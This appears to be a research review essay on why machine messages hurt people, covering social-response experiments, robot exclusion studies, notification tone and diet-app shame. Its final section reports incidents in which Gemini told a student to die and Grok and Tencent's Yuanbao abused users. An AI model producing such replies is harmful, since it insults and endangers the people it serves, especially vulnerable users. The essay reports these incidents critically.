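One explanation is evolutionary. Early humans met social behaviour only in living creatures, so responding quickly and automatically to praise or blame served them well. Computers began to send similar signals only a few decades ago, too recently for brains to have evolved a separate response. In a 2000 review, *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon describe politeness towards computers as an overlearned habit, and argue that anthropomorphism (the belief that a thing has human qualities) cannot explain it. If they are right, knowing that a watch has no opinions does little to stop its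 wearer from taking its messages personally.

### The politeness experiment

The experiment behind the phone-call comparison dates from 1994. Thirty Stanford students took part, ten in each of three groups. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure, using the original scripts:

1. Each student sat at a desktop computer and read twenty facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. The student marked how much they already knew about each one. The instructions said that the program chose facts to suit the student, but everybody saw the same twenty.
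2. The student took a multiple-choice test of twelve questions.
3. The computer marked eight answers correct for every student, whatever they had chosen, and praised its own teaching as it went through them.
4. The student rated the tutoring and scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". One group did this on the same computer, another on an identical computer in a different room, and the third on paper.

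The researchers had removed nearly every social cue. The computer had no voice or face, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I". Students who rated the computer on that same machine still gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from students who rated it on another one. The gap was roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, 1999) reported two more studies of the same question.

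The same habit might make people both polite to computers and hurt by them, but the politeness experiment is only indirect evidence about hurt, because politeness protects the computer's supposed feelings rather than the user's. Nass also described work that bears more directly on hurt, in which people took a more negative view of a telephone system that blamed them for its recognition errors than of one that blamed noise on the line.

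### Does the effect still hold?

Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper condition. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, and with groups of this size the true effect is unlikely to be much above 0.3. The replication rules out a politeness effect as large as the original one, but not a slight one.

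Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. Students in 1994 knew computers mainly as tools for email and word processing, so one that taught and praised them was new. Earlier studies partly fit this explanation, since they found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016. But the division between new and familiar technology looks inconsistent, because it treats a text chatbot as familiar in 2003 and robots as new in 2016 but familiar by 2021. Heyselaar also mentions a simpler possibility, that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite on both machines.

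If people respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are new, the effect should fade as people get used to them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory along these lines, in which people gradually learn separate "scripts" for dealing with machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that the effect will hold for language models, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could.

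Results with newer machines are mixed. In an online experiment summarised in Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots*, 244 people watched a human player leave an AI agent out of a ball game. They compensated by throwing the agent the ball more often, as people do for an excluded human, although younger participants did so less. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of small considerate choices for robots and found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people.

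### Exclusion by a computer

Research on ostracism (being ignored and excluded) measures hurt more directly. Many of these experiments use Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch in which the other players stop passing the ball to the participant after a couple of throws. Researchers then ask about mood and four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies covering 11,869 participants. On the first measure after the game, excluded people scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included people. On the last measure, about five minutes later, the gap was 0.73.

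Participants in most Cyberball studies believe that the other players are real people. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to make exclusion so trivial that it would no longer hurt. In their first study, exclusion had about the same effect on participants who believed they were playing against a computer as on those who believed they were playing with people. The second study also varied whether participants thought the other players were following a script. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, exclusion increased anger and lowered all four needs even when people knew that a computer was carrying out prewritten moves.

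The studies had 62 and 77 participants. Hartgerink and colleagues estimated the effect of exclusion at 1.63 and 1.75 standard deviations on the first measure, and 0.19 and 0.33 on the last. These figures come from one level of each study's second factor, so they don't isolate the computer condition. With so few people split among at least four groups, a moderate difference between being excluded by a human and by a computer would also be easy to miss. The studies are good evidence that exclusion can hurt even when people know a machine is doing it, but weaker evidence that it hurts as much as exclusion by a person.

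A later experiment, *Who Ignores You Matters*, did find a difference. It placed 117 people in a manufacturing scenario with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot as their co-worker. Exclusion threatened their sense of belonging, self-esteem and meaningful existence, most strongly when the co-worker was human and least when it was an industrial robot.

### Robots that leave people out

Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Excluded by Robots*, built a physical version of Cyberball. A participant sat at a table with two small robots, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a ball on a dome. The robots turned as if to throw and catch, while a magnet under the table moved a real ball between them. The game lasted about five minutes. Each of the 36 participants received 4, 13 or 29 of the 39 throws.

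Players who received only four throws reported a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence than those who received an equal share, and a worse mood, but their self-esteem was no lower. Based on the published statistics, the number of throws accounts for about half of the variation in belonging and four-fifths of the variation in control. The effect on control is partly literal, since a player who rarely gets the ball has less control of the game.

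People may answer questionnaires with what they think a researcher wants to hear, so Erel and colleagues also used a reaction-time test. People usually take longer to recognise unpleasant words than neutral ones. Excluded players were no slower with words such as "invisible", which suggests that exclusion was already on their minds. In interviews, eleven of the twelve said they had been left out. Most attributed this to the robots' intentions, but one said "maybe something is wrong with me". Seven said it was odd to have feelings about machines.

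In the German study by Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, nobody instructed the robot to exclude anyone. Thirty-five international students, in groups of five, practised job interviews with Ameca, a humanoid robot that chose whom to question. The researchers scored exclusion as follows:

exclusion = 1 − (questions and responses directed at this person ÷ all questions and responses)

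In a group of five, an equal share gives a score of 0.80. Feelings of being ignored rose more steeply above about 0.89, where a student received roughly half an equal share. Students who received less attention felt more ignored (a standardised coefficient of 0.41), and those who felt more ignored reported that their needs were less fulfilled (−0.70). Attention had no significant direct effect on need fulfilment once the analysis included the feeling of being ignored.

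The students' explanations mattered as well. Twenty-two thought that where they stood had influenced the robot most, which the data supported, while seven pointed to the content of their answers. A candidate who blames her answers may conclude that her German is poor instead of moving to a different position. However, the robot's choices were not random, so the study cannot establish that a lack of attention caused the feelings.

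People may also feel left out when robots communicate with each other. *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock, 2023) compared robots that exchanged information silently, in beeps or in ordinary language. Beeps led to less trust and stronger feelings of exclusion, perhaps because people could tell that the robots were talking but couldn't follow what they said.

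### Robots that reject or discourage people

Experiments with talking robots are more relevant here than those on exclusion, which involves no hurtful words. Erel and colleagues describe one in which a robot played Connect 4 with participants and then told some of them that it did not want to play with them again. Those participants' self-esteem fell compared with that of participants the robot did not reject.

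In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019), forty people played 35 rounds of a strategy game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each round, the player chose one of eight gates, knowing the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard. Pepper made encouraging remarks to half of the players and discouraging ones to the rest, such as "I have to say you are a terrible player". The remarks did not depend on how well anyone played.

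People who heard the discouraging remarks were less happy afterwards and liked the activity less. Roth and colleagues also estimated how rationally each group played, using a standard model in which the probability of choosing gate *c* is

P(c) = exp(λU_c) / Σ exp(λU_j)

U is a gate's expected payoff, and the sum covers all eight gates. A player with a λ of zero chooses at random, and players with a higher λ pick the best gate more reliably. The estimated λ was 0.51 for the discouraged group and 0.58 for the encouraged group. This is weak evidence that insults impair thinking. Sixteen discouraged players beat the robot, compared with fifteen encouraged ones, and among those who later played a second session, the discouraged players had been more rational in the first. The study also had no silent robot for comparison, so the difference in mood could mean that encouragement helped, that discouragement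 hurt, or both.

In the interviews, one participant disliked what the robot said but added, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". Another, responding to the same kind of remark, said that it "kept making me doubt myself". Someone who doesn't blame a machine for its words may still find that they affect how she sees herself.

### From a social cue to a conclusion about oneself

These findings suggest that a social cue can lead, through a series of steps, to a person thinking less of himself. Alberts and colleagues, who provide much of the reasoning, point to humanlike cues, apparent agency and social roles. Each role brings its own standards.

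Suppose a man wakes at four in the morning and asks a sleep-coaching app how to get back to sleep. The app gives some advice and adds, "You've asked this before."

| Link | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social cues | The app has a name and addresses him directly | Experiments vary this: exclusion by a human hurt more than exclusion by an industrial robot |
| A viewpoint | He takes the remark as the coach's opinion of him | Excluded players in interviews often spoke of the robots' intentions, but a scripted computer also hurt people |
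| Expectations of a role | A coach should encourage him | Inferred; none of these experiments gave one remark to systems in different roles |
| A violation | The remark sounds impatient | Partly tested: students felt more ignored as their share of attention fell |
| A conclusion about himself | He decides that he is a hopeless case | Mixed: self-esteem fell after a robot's spoken rejection but not after exclusion from the ball game |

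Participants in the study by Zadro and colleagues felt hurt when scripted computer players excluded them, even though they knew those players had no choice about where to throw. This is a problem for any account in which people must attribute a viewpoint to a machine before it can hurt them. Kipling Williams, who co-wrote the study, later proposed that people respond to ostracism in stages. They first react by reflex, before considering who excluded them or why, and then reflect on what happened and begin to recover. This resembles Simpson's distinction between raw and processed offence. On this view, the man could feel stung by the remark before he forms any idea of what the coach thinks.

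Williams's model predicts that circumstances will affect people's initial reflex to exclusion less than the later stage, when they interpret what happened. Hartgerink and colleagues tested this and found little support for it. In the 52 experiments that varied another factor besides exclusion, that factor already changed the size of exclusion's effect on the first measure. People may therefore start interpreting the exclusion almost immediately, or the first questionnaire may come too late to capture a pure reflex.

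The evidence is weakest for lasting effects on how people see themselves. Most of these experiments took only minutes, and asking people how they feel right after a game doesn't show whether they think less of themselves the next day. In the robot ball game, the researchers also explained the deception to the players and made sure they left in good spirits, which was ethical but prevented anyone from observing longer-term effects.

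### One sentence in three roles

If the sleepless man saw the same remark, "You've asked this before", in small type beneath a list of search results, he would probably treat it as a record, like a link that changes colour after he has clicked on it. He expects a search box to find things, not to be patient with him, so the remark would violate few of his expectations.

The same words sound like an assessment when they come from a coach, who is supposed to care whether he followed the earlier advice. They could suggest boredom when they come from a companion app that calls itself his friend. Friends put up with hearing about the same worry many times, so a friend who points out the repetition may be asking him to stop.

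A social role can also make a remark easier to accept. People expect a coach to correct them, and many would feel cheated by one who never did. "You went to bed too late again" might be useful from a sleep coach but unpleasant from a companion. A role therefore changes which remarks count as a failure, rather than making machines more hurtful in general. The role of friend seems riskier than that of coach because people expect acceptance from a friend as well as help. Alberts and colleagues similarly argue that an insensitive remark may be more likely to upset users when it comes from a system that acts like a friend or therapist.

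Other features could strengthen the effect in different ways:

- **Speaking first.** The man chose to ask his question at four in the morning. If the coach sends the remark at lunchtime instead, he may feel that someone decided he needed telling. Alberts and colleagues argue that starting a conversation makes a system seem more like an agent, and they mention an earlier study in which people found ordinary notifications rude while accepting that nobody had necessarily meant offence.
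- **Remembering the user.** As with the Father's Day reminder, memory raises the standard. If he told the app last week that he lies awake because his brother is ill, an app that can count his questions should also recall the reason.
- **Being overheard.** If a bedside speaker reads the sentence aloud and wakes his wife, he has her opinion to worry about, just as the owner of the pill dispenser had her guests'.

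All of these are plausible, but the experiments described so far don't test them separately. An experiment could do so by having systems that differ only in their role, or only in whether they speak first, say the same sentence to people, and then measuring how those people feel about themselves. It would also need to record who chose which system, because companion users may react differently from search users for reasons unrelated to the role. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) suggests that people who want social connection are more likely to see a chatbot as humanlike, although chronic loneliness may have the opposite effect by making people distrustful.

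### Why people also feel less judged by machines

Much research suggests, however, that people often tell computers things they would hide from another person, because they expect the computer not to think badly of them. *It's only a computer* (2014) applied this idea to clinical interviews. It predicted that people interviewed by a "virtual human", an animated interviewer on a screen, would be less afraid to disclose personal information and less concerned with making a good impression.

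In a study published the same year, Gale Lucas and colleagues told some participants that a computer was running the virtual interviewer and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosure and less effort to manage the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

Other experiments found that people make less social effort with a computer. In a study by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, challenged the Stanford theory with a text conversation where the partner was always a program. Participants who thought they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship.

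Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, studied embarrassing situations such as buying medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. Customers felt less judged by a robot than by a human employee, and preferred the robot for that reason. The same was true when the robot or employee confronted them with their own mistake. This last finding is the strongest evidence against the idea that a machine's criticism must hurt, because the customers were hearing about something they had done wrong rather than only disclosing something.

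The findings on ostracism and disclosure are compatible. A person can be confident that a computer will not gossip about her or think less of her, and still feel hurt when it ignores her. Disclosure studies also usually compare a machine with a human, whereas most ostracism studies compare being excluded with being included. A robot's rebuke could therefore hurt less than a shop assistant's and still hurt more than no rebuke. Someone who has to ask about an embarrassing illness may find even a slightly tactless chatbot less upsetting than a person.

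### Do humanlike cues remove the protection?

Chatbot makers often give their products names, voices and expressions of feeling to make them more engaging. If people feel safe with a chatbot because no one is there to judge them, these cues might make them feel less safe. Holthöwer and van Doorn found that customers had a stronger sense of another presence with a highly humanlike robot than with a machine-like one, and felt more judged by it. The gradient from industrial robot to human in *Who Ignores You Matters* is consistent with this result.

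Survey research gives less cause for concern. Tourangeau (2001) considered whether humanlike features in a computer survey would bring back social desirability effects, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In web and telephone experiments published with Mick Couper and Darby Steiger in 2003, he found that such features had few effects on answers to sensitive questions. Lucas and colleagues used a virtual interviewer with a face and a voice, and people were more open when they believed that no human was behind it. The interviewer looked the same to everyone, so the difference came from that belief.

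Telling users that they are talking to an AI might therefore preserve some of the protection, even if the system has a friendly name. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* notes that such disclosure leaves the cues in place but may change how users interpret them. The effect is harder to predict for a companion that says plainly that it is an AI but also remembers every confession and calls itself a friend. Its users may have chosen it because they expected not to be judged, and a remark such as "You've asked this before" would violate the expectation that made them willing to ask.

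## What makes reminders and other automated messages feel insulting?

*Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2024) used a survey to find out which everyday messages bother people, and why. In the experiments on exclusion and rejection, by contrast, researchers decided in advance what the machine would do. The survey, run in August 2022, covered 80 adult smartphone users in English-speaking countries, more than half of them in the UK. It asked whether the tone or phrasing of a notification had ever annoyed them, then asked the same about other automated systems that speak as if they were people, such as self-checkout machines. Respondents gave 84 examples of notifications and 62 of other systems.

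Eleven of them then switched on notifications for all their apps except email and personal messaging. For up to a week, they kept a diary of the messages that bothered them, noting what was wrong with each one and how they would improve it. They made 125 entries over a combined total of about 70 days, though one person made 24 and another made none. Each person also gave an interview and joined a small workshop on how systems such as a therapy chatbot or a robot carer should speak.

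The researchers sorted the complaints into seven themes:

| Theme | What people objected to | Survey respondents | Diary entries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on emotions | A system that acts hurt, or makes the user feel bad | 21% | 10% | 5 of 11 |
| Pushiness | Orders, shouting and nagging | 26% | 20% | 1 of 11 |
| "Mothering" | Parental concern or control | 8% | 5% | 6 of 11 |
| Passive aggression | Judgement through sarcasm or hints | 6% | 0% | 0 of 11 |
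| Contextual insensitivity | Innocent words at the wrong moment | 50% | 30% | 10 of 11 |
| Wrong tone | Language too friendly, childish or parental for the system's role | 35% | 22% | 8 of 11 |
| Faked care | A generic message that pretends to personal interest | 39% | 15% | 5 of 11 |

These figures don't measure how often these messages cause harm. The researchers asked for bad examples, so the survey column gives the share of people whose answers touched on a theme, however rarely it happened to them. The column adds up to 185% because many people's answers touched on several themes. In the diaries, nobody counted the notifications that bothered no one, and participants had switched on messages they might normally have silenced.

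People's answers also varied with how they were asked. Only 8% of survey respondents mentioned mothering, but it came up in six of the eleven interviews, while passive aggression appeared only in the survey. Alberts and colleagues say they wanted to understand people's reasons, not how often bad experiences occur. The most dependable result is probably that contextual insensitivity came first in the survey, the diaries and the interviews, though this broad theme also includes plain interruptions.

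### Pressure by design and offence by accident

The first four themes in the table are social dark patterns, and the other three are social anti-patterns. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into something they would otherwise avoid, such as accepting tracking cookies because the button for refusing is hard to find. A social dark pattern does this with social cues. Some respondents described apps that claimed to miss them or tried to make them feel guilty for ignoring a message. One said they felt sad about "hurting" an app but wanted to be free to ignore it.

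"Anti-pattern" comes from software engineering, where it means a common solution that turns out to do more harm than good. A social anti-pattern is a social design that offends people in ways its designers did not foresee. For example, a designer might have an app call its users "sweetie" to sound warm, but some users might find it sexist.

A well-meant reminder can be a social dark pattern or an anti-pattern. One respondent's phone announced that bedtime was approaching and it was time to wind down. The respondent, who was neither sleepy nor out having fun, felt bad about not being ready for bed. The reminder is a social dark pattern if its designers were counting on that guilt, even though sleep is good for people, and an anti-pattern if they only wanted to mention the time.

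Alberts and colleagues say that a dark pattern doesn't require bad intentions, because even a reminder to eat healthily can work by shaming people. They make an exception for methods that people knowingly choose to help them meet their own goals. But they define anti-patterns by what designers failed to anticipate, so designers' intentions still matter in distinguishing the two. A more practical test is whether the message would still work if the user felt no guilt or pressure. A pill dispenser's "You forgot again" would pass if its owner only needed to know that she had missed a tablet. A language app's crying mascot would fail, because it conveys only that somebody is supposedly upset.

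Companies often choose such messages by testing them. Duolingo, a language-learning app with an owl as its mascot, has sent learners an email that reads "I'm not above begging. Do your lesson." According to The Straits Times' *How a little green owl taught me French… up to a point* (2026), Duolingo's engineers use machine learning on millions of notifications to find the ones that are most effective at getting people to complete lessons. Cursor's *Guilt-tripped by an owl*, a column in a Dutch university magazine, describes tests of which image of a crying owl best persuades people to return. Such testing will select guilt-inducing messages whenever they get more lessons done, even if nobody at the company set out to make learners feel guilty.

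Language models can now also write the candidate messages. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes an online shopping system whose model-optimised messages were 15% shorter than the templates they replaced. Click-through rose by 12.5% and conversions by 8.3%, but neither measure shows whether customers liked the messages or felt pressured by them.

### The climber and the step goal

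One diary entry was about a notification that read "you've achieved 73% of your step goal". The participant had just gone mountain climbing for the first time and was proud of himself.

The app compared his step count with a target. If the target was 10,000, a common default, he had taken 7,300 steps. The message was presumably accurate, and the word "achieved" suggests that someone meant it as encouragement. But a percentage of a goal also draws attention to the missing part, in this case 27%. It presents the step count as the measure of how well he had done, on a day when each step uphill took far more effort than a step on a pavement. He could feel that the app had belittled his day without imagining that it disapproved of him.

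To be tactful, a person would have needed to know that he had climbed his first mountain, was proud of it, and no longer cared about the step goal that evening. A phone can often detect a gain in height, and its past records might indicate that the climb was unusual, but it would have to ask him whether he was proud.

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) suggests how much information such a message might need. Participants recalled five moments from the past week and described each under twenty headings, including mood, health, location and recent exercise. Language models then decided whether an exercise prompt suited each moment and wrote one only if it did. The option to send nothing would have helped the climber. But participants supplied the context themselves, after the event, and few people would enter that much information several times a day for a step counter.

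A friend who knew only the number of steps would probably have asked how the day went before commenting on it. An app can avoid a tactless remark by reporting only the step count. "7,300 steps today" would have given the climber the same information without judging his day, and he could have decided what the number meant.

Messages that claim less also protect privacy. Another participant received a mid-afternoon notification about ordering alcoholic drinks, which she found insensitive because she used to drink more than she liked. An app could try to avoid this by learning her history, but she might not want it to have that information. Some participants found it "creepy" when systems seemed to have too much information about them. An app that promoted alcohol only to people who had asked for such offers would not need any information about her past.

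### Friendliness without a friendship

Many complaints were about messages meant to be pleasant. An investing app told one respondent "well done" and "good job". Others disliked pet names and affectionate emojis from companies, and compared them to a stranger in the street behaving like an old friend. Several said such familiarity has to be earned. Praise from an investing app resembles praise for zero steps, because in both cases the person never gave the system the standing to praise them.

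Participants objected to faked care even though it did not fool them. They knew that everyone who opened the app would be asked the same question about their day. Some found it condescending that a company expected them to believe in its concern or to play along. This complicates the early Stanford research, which encouraged designers to add flattery and small talk because people responded well to them even from a computer. After years of friendly marketing, people may take friendliness as a sign that someone wants something. Alberts adds in her thesis that an overly sweet tone can make a tactless request sound passive-aggressive, and that a message stops being charming when it is repeated.

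Self-checkout machines drew complaints for giving orders aloud in front of other people, rather than for false friendliness. One respondent described a machine that began telling her to remove her shopping as soon as she had paid, as loudly as if she were hard of hearing. Another said that when a machine wrongly detects an unscanned item and repeats its instruction, it sounds like an accusation of theft. A shy respondent said the volume alone made them anxious. A quieter voice or a message on the screen might help these respondents, but rewording the instructions would do little.

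### Diet, fitness and language apps

Evidence on diet apps suggests that even plain wording can hurt when an app has already given its user something to feel ashamed of. For *Living well?* (2025), Sheen, Porter and colleagues, from University College London and two other British universities, collected 58,881 posts from X about five of the highest-earning fitness apps. Using a word list, they classified 13,799 of the posts as negative, and about 60% of those were about MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter.

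Many of the posts about emotions were responses to notifications asking people to log a meal. One user didn't want to log dinner because they were ashamed of having eaten a Domino's pizza. Others wrote scripts in which the app asks about breakfast and the user admits to having had only coffee. A request to log dinner doesn't criticise anybody, but the app also sets a daily limit, and a person who has gone over it knows the log will show that.

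Other messages did contain a judgement. One user was furious that the app had responded to a banana at lunch with a warning to stay below 56 grams of sugar. As with the climber, the app compared a number with a target without accounting for what the number represented. Another user had logged meals for 97 days, missed one, and saw the count go back to zero. The reset contained no unkind words, but it gave the user no credit for the 97 days.

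The study is weaker than the size of its collection suggests. A statistical model grouped the posts into ten topics and chose 20 typical posts for each. The researchers kept six of the topics, so their themes rest on about 120 posts. A post celebrating weight loss could be misclassified as a complaint because "loss" was on the word list. Many posts were jokes, so the people who wrote them may have been less ashamed than they sounded, or may have joked because they were ashamed. The posts are also several years old, because X cut off the researchers' access to its data in February 2023.

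The messages' effect on people's health is less clear. *A systematic search and review* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports two surveys in which almost three quarters of women with eating disorders thought MyFitnessPal had contributed at least somewhat to their illness. It also cites an experiment that found no evidence that using the app caused symptoms. Neither the surveys nor the experiment separated the effect of the notifications from that of the calorie counting.

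Reactions to Duolingo are more divided. One diary participant disliked feeling obliged by the message "Got 3 minutes now?" But most users who shared screenshots of guilt-tripping notifications online considered the messages part of the app's charm, according to The Sun Malaysia. One, who had practised for 1,567 days in a row, called the app her "longest toxic relationship". People who keep using Duolingo that long probably enjoy its jokes, and those who felt insulted may have deleted it.

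### Reminders written by language models

Reminders that a language model tailors to the occasion can still misjudge it. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), eight university students spent a week with a system that read their calendars, picked out events that might be stressful and sent supportive messages about them. It often picked routine events, and one student resented the "unsolicited advice". Another had been looking forward to an event but began to wonder whether they were anxious after a message asked if they felt excitement, anxiety or both. A third was going to watch a show and received an exercise for performing in it.

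These are the same kinds of mistake as the step-goal message, but here the system was also guessing at people's feelings. A fixed template that reads "Concert, 7 p.m." involves no such guess. A more personal message relies on more assumptions about the person, and a few words in a calendar are a poor basis for them. Some students valued the messages, including those about routine events, because the messages made them stop and think. The researchers checked all messages daily and never had to intervene, so the failures were mild.

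The students also found the messages too formal and generic. The study recommends a more colloquial tone, which is nearly the opposite of what Alberts and colleagues' participants wanted. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) also suggests that some people want warmer messages. It tested an AI assistant that asks people to state what they mean to do and alerts them when they drift off task. Some users said that its praise made them feel proud and recognised, while one participant complained that plain reminders conveyed obligations "without a sense of warmth or companionship". Perhaps users didn't find the praise patronising because it came when they were on task, unlike the praise for zero steps.

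A message's content can matter as much as its style. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a language model personalised several types of exercise prompts. People rated prompts about the benefits of exercise higher than prompts about the downsides of inactivity. Personalising the prompts evidently did not stop people from preferring encouragement to warnings.

### Medication prompts and care robots

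Prompts about medicine and meals are harder to avoid than those from a language app, because the person may depend on them. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) warns that care technology in the home can make older people feel watched or judged. It compares systems that ask for confirmation before acting, act but let the user undo the action, or act entirely on their own. The comparison is useful because a reminder that is easy to overrule leaves the person in charge of her own medicine.

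*Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?* surveyed people about what they would accept from a robot. Older respondents were less willing than younger ones to have it remind them about meals and drinks. The paper explains this with Brown and Levinson's idea of face, in which a reminder can threaten a person's freedom to act because it sounds like an order. But the theory also treats advice and monitoring as threats, and the age groups did not differ significantly on those. Perhaps a reminder to eat is more insulting because it suggests that a person can no longer manage something so basic. The respondents were imagining a robot and might have felt differently about a real one.

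*When a notification at the right time is not enough* cites a field trial in which only a third of older users found a robot's reminders useful and many cancelled them. Yet they rated reminders among the robot's best features. The robot often failed to deliver reminders when it should have, so the cancellations may reflect irritation with its unreliability as much as with how it gave reminders.

*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) offers the clearest evidence that a robot can remind people without insulting them. Eight families lived for about four days with Temi, a wheeled robot that delivered 77 reminders about homework, chores and bedtime. Several parents thought their children took reminders better from the robot, and one contrasted the robot with her own "nagging parent mode". When Temi wrongly reminded a boy about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend, he laughed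 and corrected it, and it asked what the book was.

The boy could correct the robot immediately, which may have turned a false accusation into a joke. By contrast, one of Alberts and colleagues' respondents compared a mothering app to "a parent you can't chat back to". The families had also helped to plan the reminders, and four days is too short for the novelty to wear off, though one child did tell the robot to shut up when it announced bedtime.

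Adults may be less forgiving of a robot that speaks first. ElliQ is a companion robot for older people that looks like a small lamp beside a screen. It can light up and talk when its owner enters the room, and it can suggest stretching exercises (Fortune, 2026). Researchers at the University of Melbourne interviewed 16 older people about ElliQ and similar robots. Opinions were divided, and some people were enthusiastic about the information and activities the robots offered.

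Frequent messages don't always annoy people. In *CalmReminder* (2026), parents of children with hyperactivity received twelve prompts a day during one stage of the study. Parents generally found occasional prompts less intrusive, but some preferred twelve a day because it helped them reflect. Users of the health app in *It felt more real* (2025) found the number of messages almost exactly right, rating it 1.95 on a scale from 1 (too few) to 3 (too many), but some found the content random or irrelevant.

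Each of these studies tested one system, but most people get messages from many. Alberts's thesis opens with an imaginary morning in which a woman called Sam receives demands from a therapy chatbot, a language app, several games and a self-checkout, and wonders how she has managed to disappoint all her wellbeing apps. A company that tested only its own messages would miss this problem, because they might be tolerable on their own.

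### What people wanted instead

Alberts and colleagues also asked participants how they would improve the messages. The most common suggestion, from 61% of survey respondents, was a neutral and direct way of speaking. By "neutral" they meant something between monotonous and excited, and some were happy with a "please". The survey also found that 44% wanted machines to stay in their role as a tool or service. One participant said a weather app should give the weather without predicting a great day.

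Only 13% of survey respondents suggested more control over how systems address them, but the interviews show why it matters. One participant said he could ask a friend or partner to remind him only once, but he couldn't negotiate with an app. A trans participant's banking app kept using a legal name that the participant doesn't use in daily life. A field for a preferred name would make those messages respectful in a way that no change of tone could.

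The researchers turned such comments into recommendations for designers. Some match the duties to affirm autonomy, competence and self-worth, but others go beyond them: systems should be open about what they can do and whose interests they serve, let people negotiate how they are treated, and respect personal boundaries.

Participants disagreed about where a warmer manner belongs. One workshop group thought human likeness suited smart home devices and companion robots for older people, and that a tutor for young children should be casual and fun. Another group warned that older people may be especially sensitive to condescension. Some participants thought better technology would not change their minds, and one said she would never be comfortable with a computer treating her as a person would. A familiar tone might become more acceptable as people get used to a system, but one participant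 found notifications less appealing the more he received.

The wider evidence suggests that not everyone prefers neutral messages. Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on notifications may have made participants think mainly of marketing and unwanted chores, where a friendly voice is easy to distrust. The students with the calendar system and the users of the attention assistant were reacting to tools meant to support them, and some wanted more warmth. A neutral default with an optional warmer tone would suit people with either preference better than using one style for everyone.

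Being able to choose the tone would not have helped the climber, though, because the message he received was already short and fairly neutral. He needed a way to tell the app that the day's goal no longer applied. The woman who received the alcohol promotion similarly complained that her health app gave her no way to explain that she was going through an emotional time.

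## When do chatbots insult, dismiss or lecture people?

A company can review every notification template in advance, but chatbots compose their replies on the spot, so their makers often learn about an offensive reply from the person who received it. Hostile replies make the news, but dismissive and preachy ones are probably more common.

### Overt hostility

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, asked Google's chatbot Gemini for homework help on the challenges facing ageing adults. One reply, addressed to "human", read, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It also called him a burden on society and asked him to die. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy was scared for more than a day, and his sister, who was sitting next to him, wanted to throw all her devices out of the window.

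Google called the reply "non-sensical", said it violated company policy, and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. Nothing Reddy had asked could explain the message, but its meaning was clear, which is why it hurt. Some people online suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into writing it. Reddy denied this, and Google did not answer questions about whether it was possible. The siblings worried most about how the message might affect someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm, for whom it could have been a harmful influence as well as an insult.

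Grok's abuse of a user on X in March 2025 was different because the user had provoked it. The user asked for a list of "10 best mutuals" (accounts that follow each other), got no answer and made some harsh comments. Grok then replied in Hindi with slang and abuse. India's technology ministry contacted X to find out why, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). The exchange was public, so it could have embarrassed the user, but it could also pass for banter, since both sides were rude.

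In January 2026, a user who wanted help with code from Yuanbao, a chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent built into the messaging app WeChat, received replies that included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that this happened twice within two hours. Tencent apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly". In the fuller statement quoted by EyeShenzhen (2026), the company said that the user had done nothing to trigger the replies. It also denied that an employee had written them, because people on Chinese social media found the irritation so convincing that they suspected a human.

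A month later, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image on Chinese New Year's Eve. After he tried several times to adjust it, the greeting in the picture became an obscenity about his mother. Tencent attributed this to abnormal output in multi-turn conversations, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

Both Yuanbao users had been asking for changes to earlier work. Language models learn from human writing, where people often lose patience when they have to redo a task, so repeated corrections may make an irritable reply more likely. This is a guess, since Tencent has not explained the failures in detail, and it wouldn't account for the Gemini message.

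Companies may be right that such replies are rare, but tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day. If it insulted only one in a million of them each day, that would still be dozens of people.

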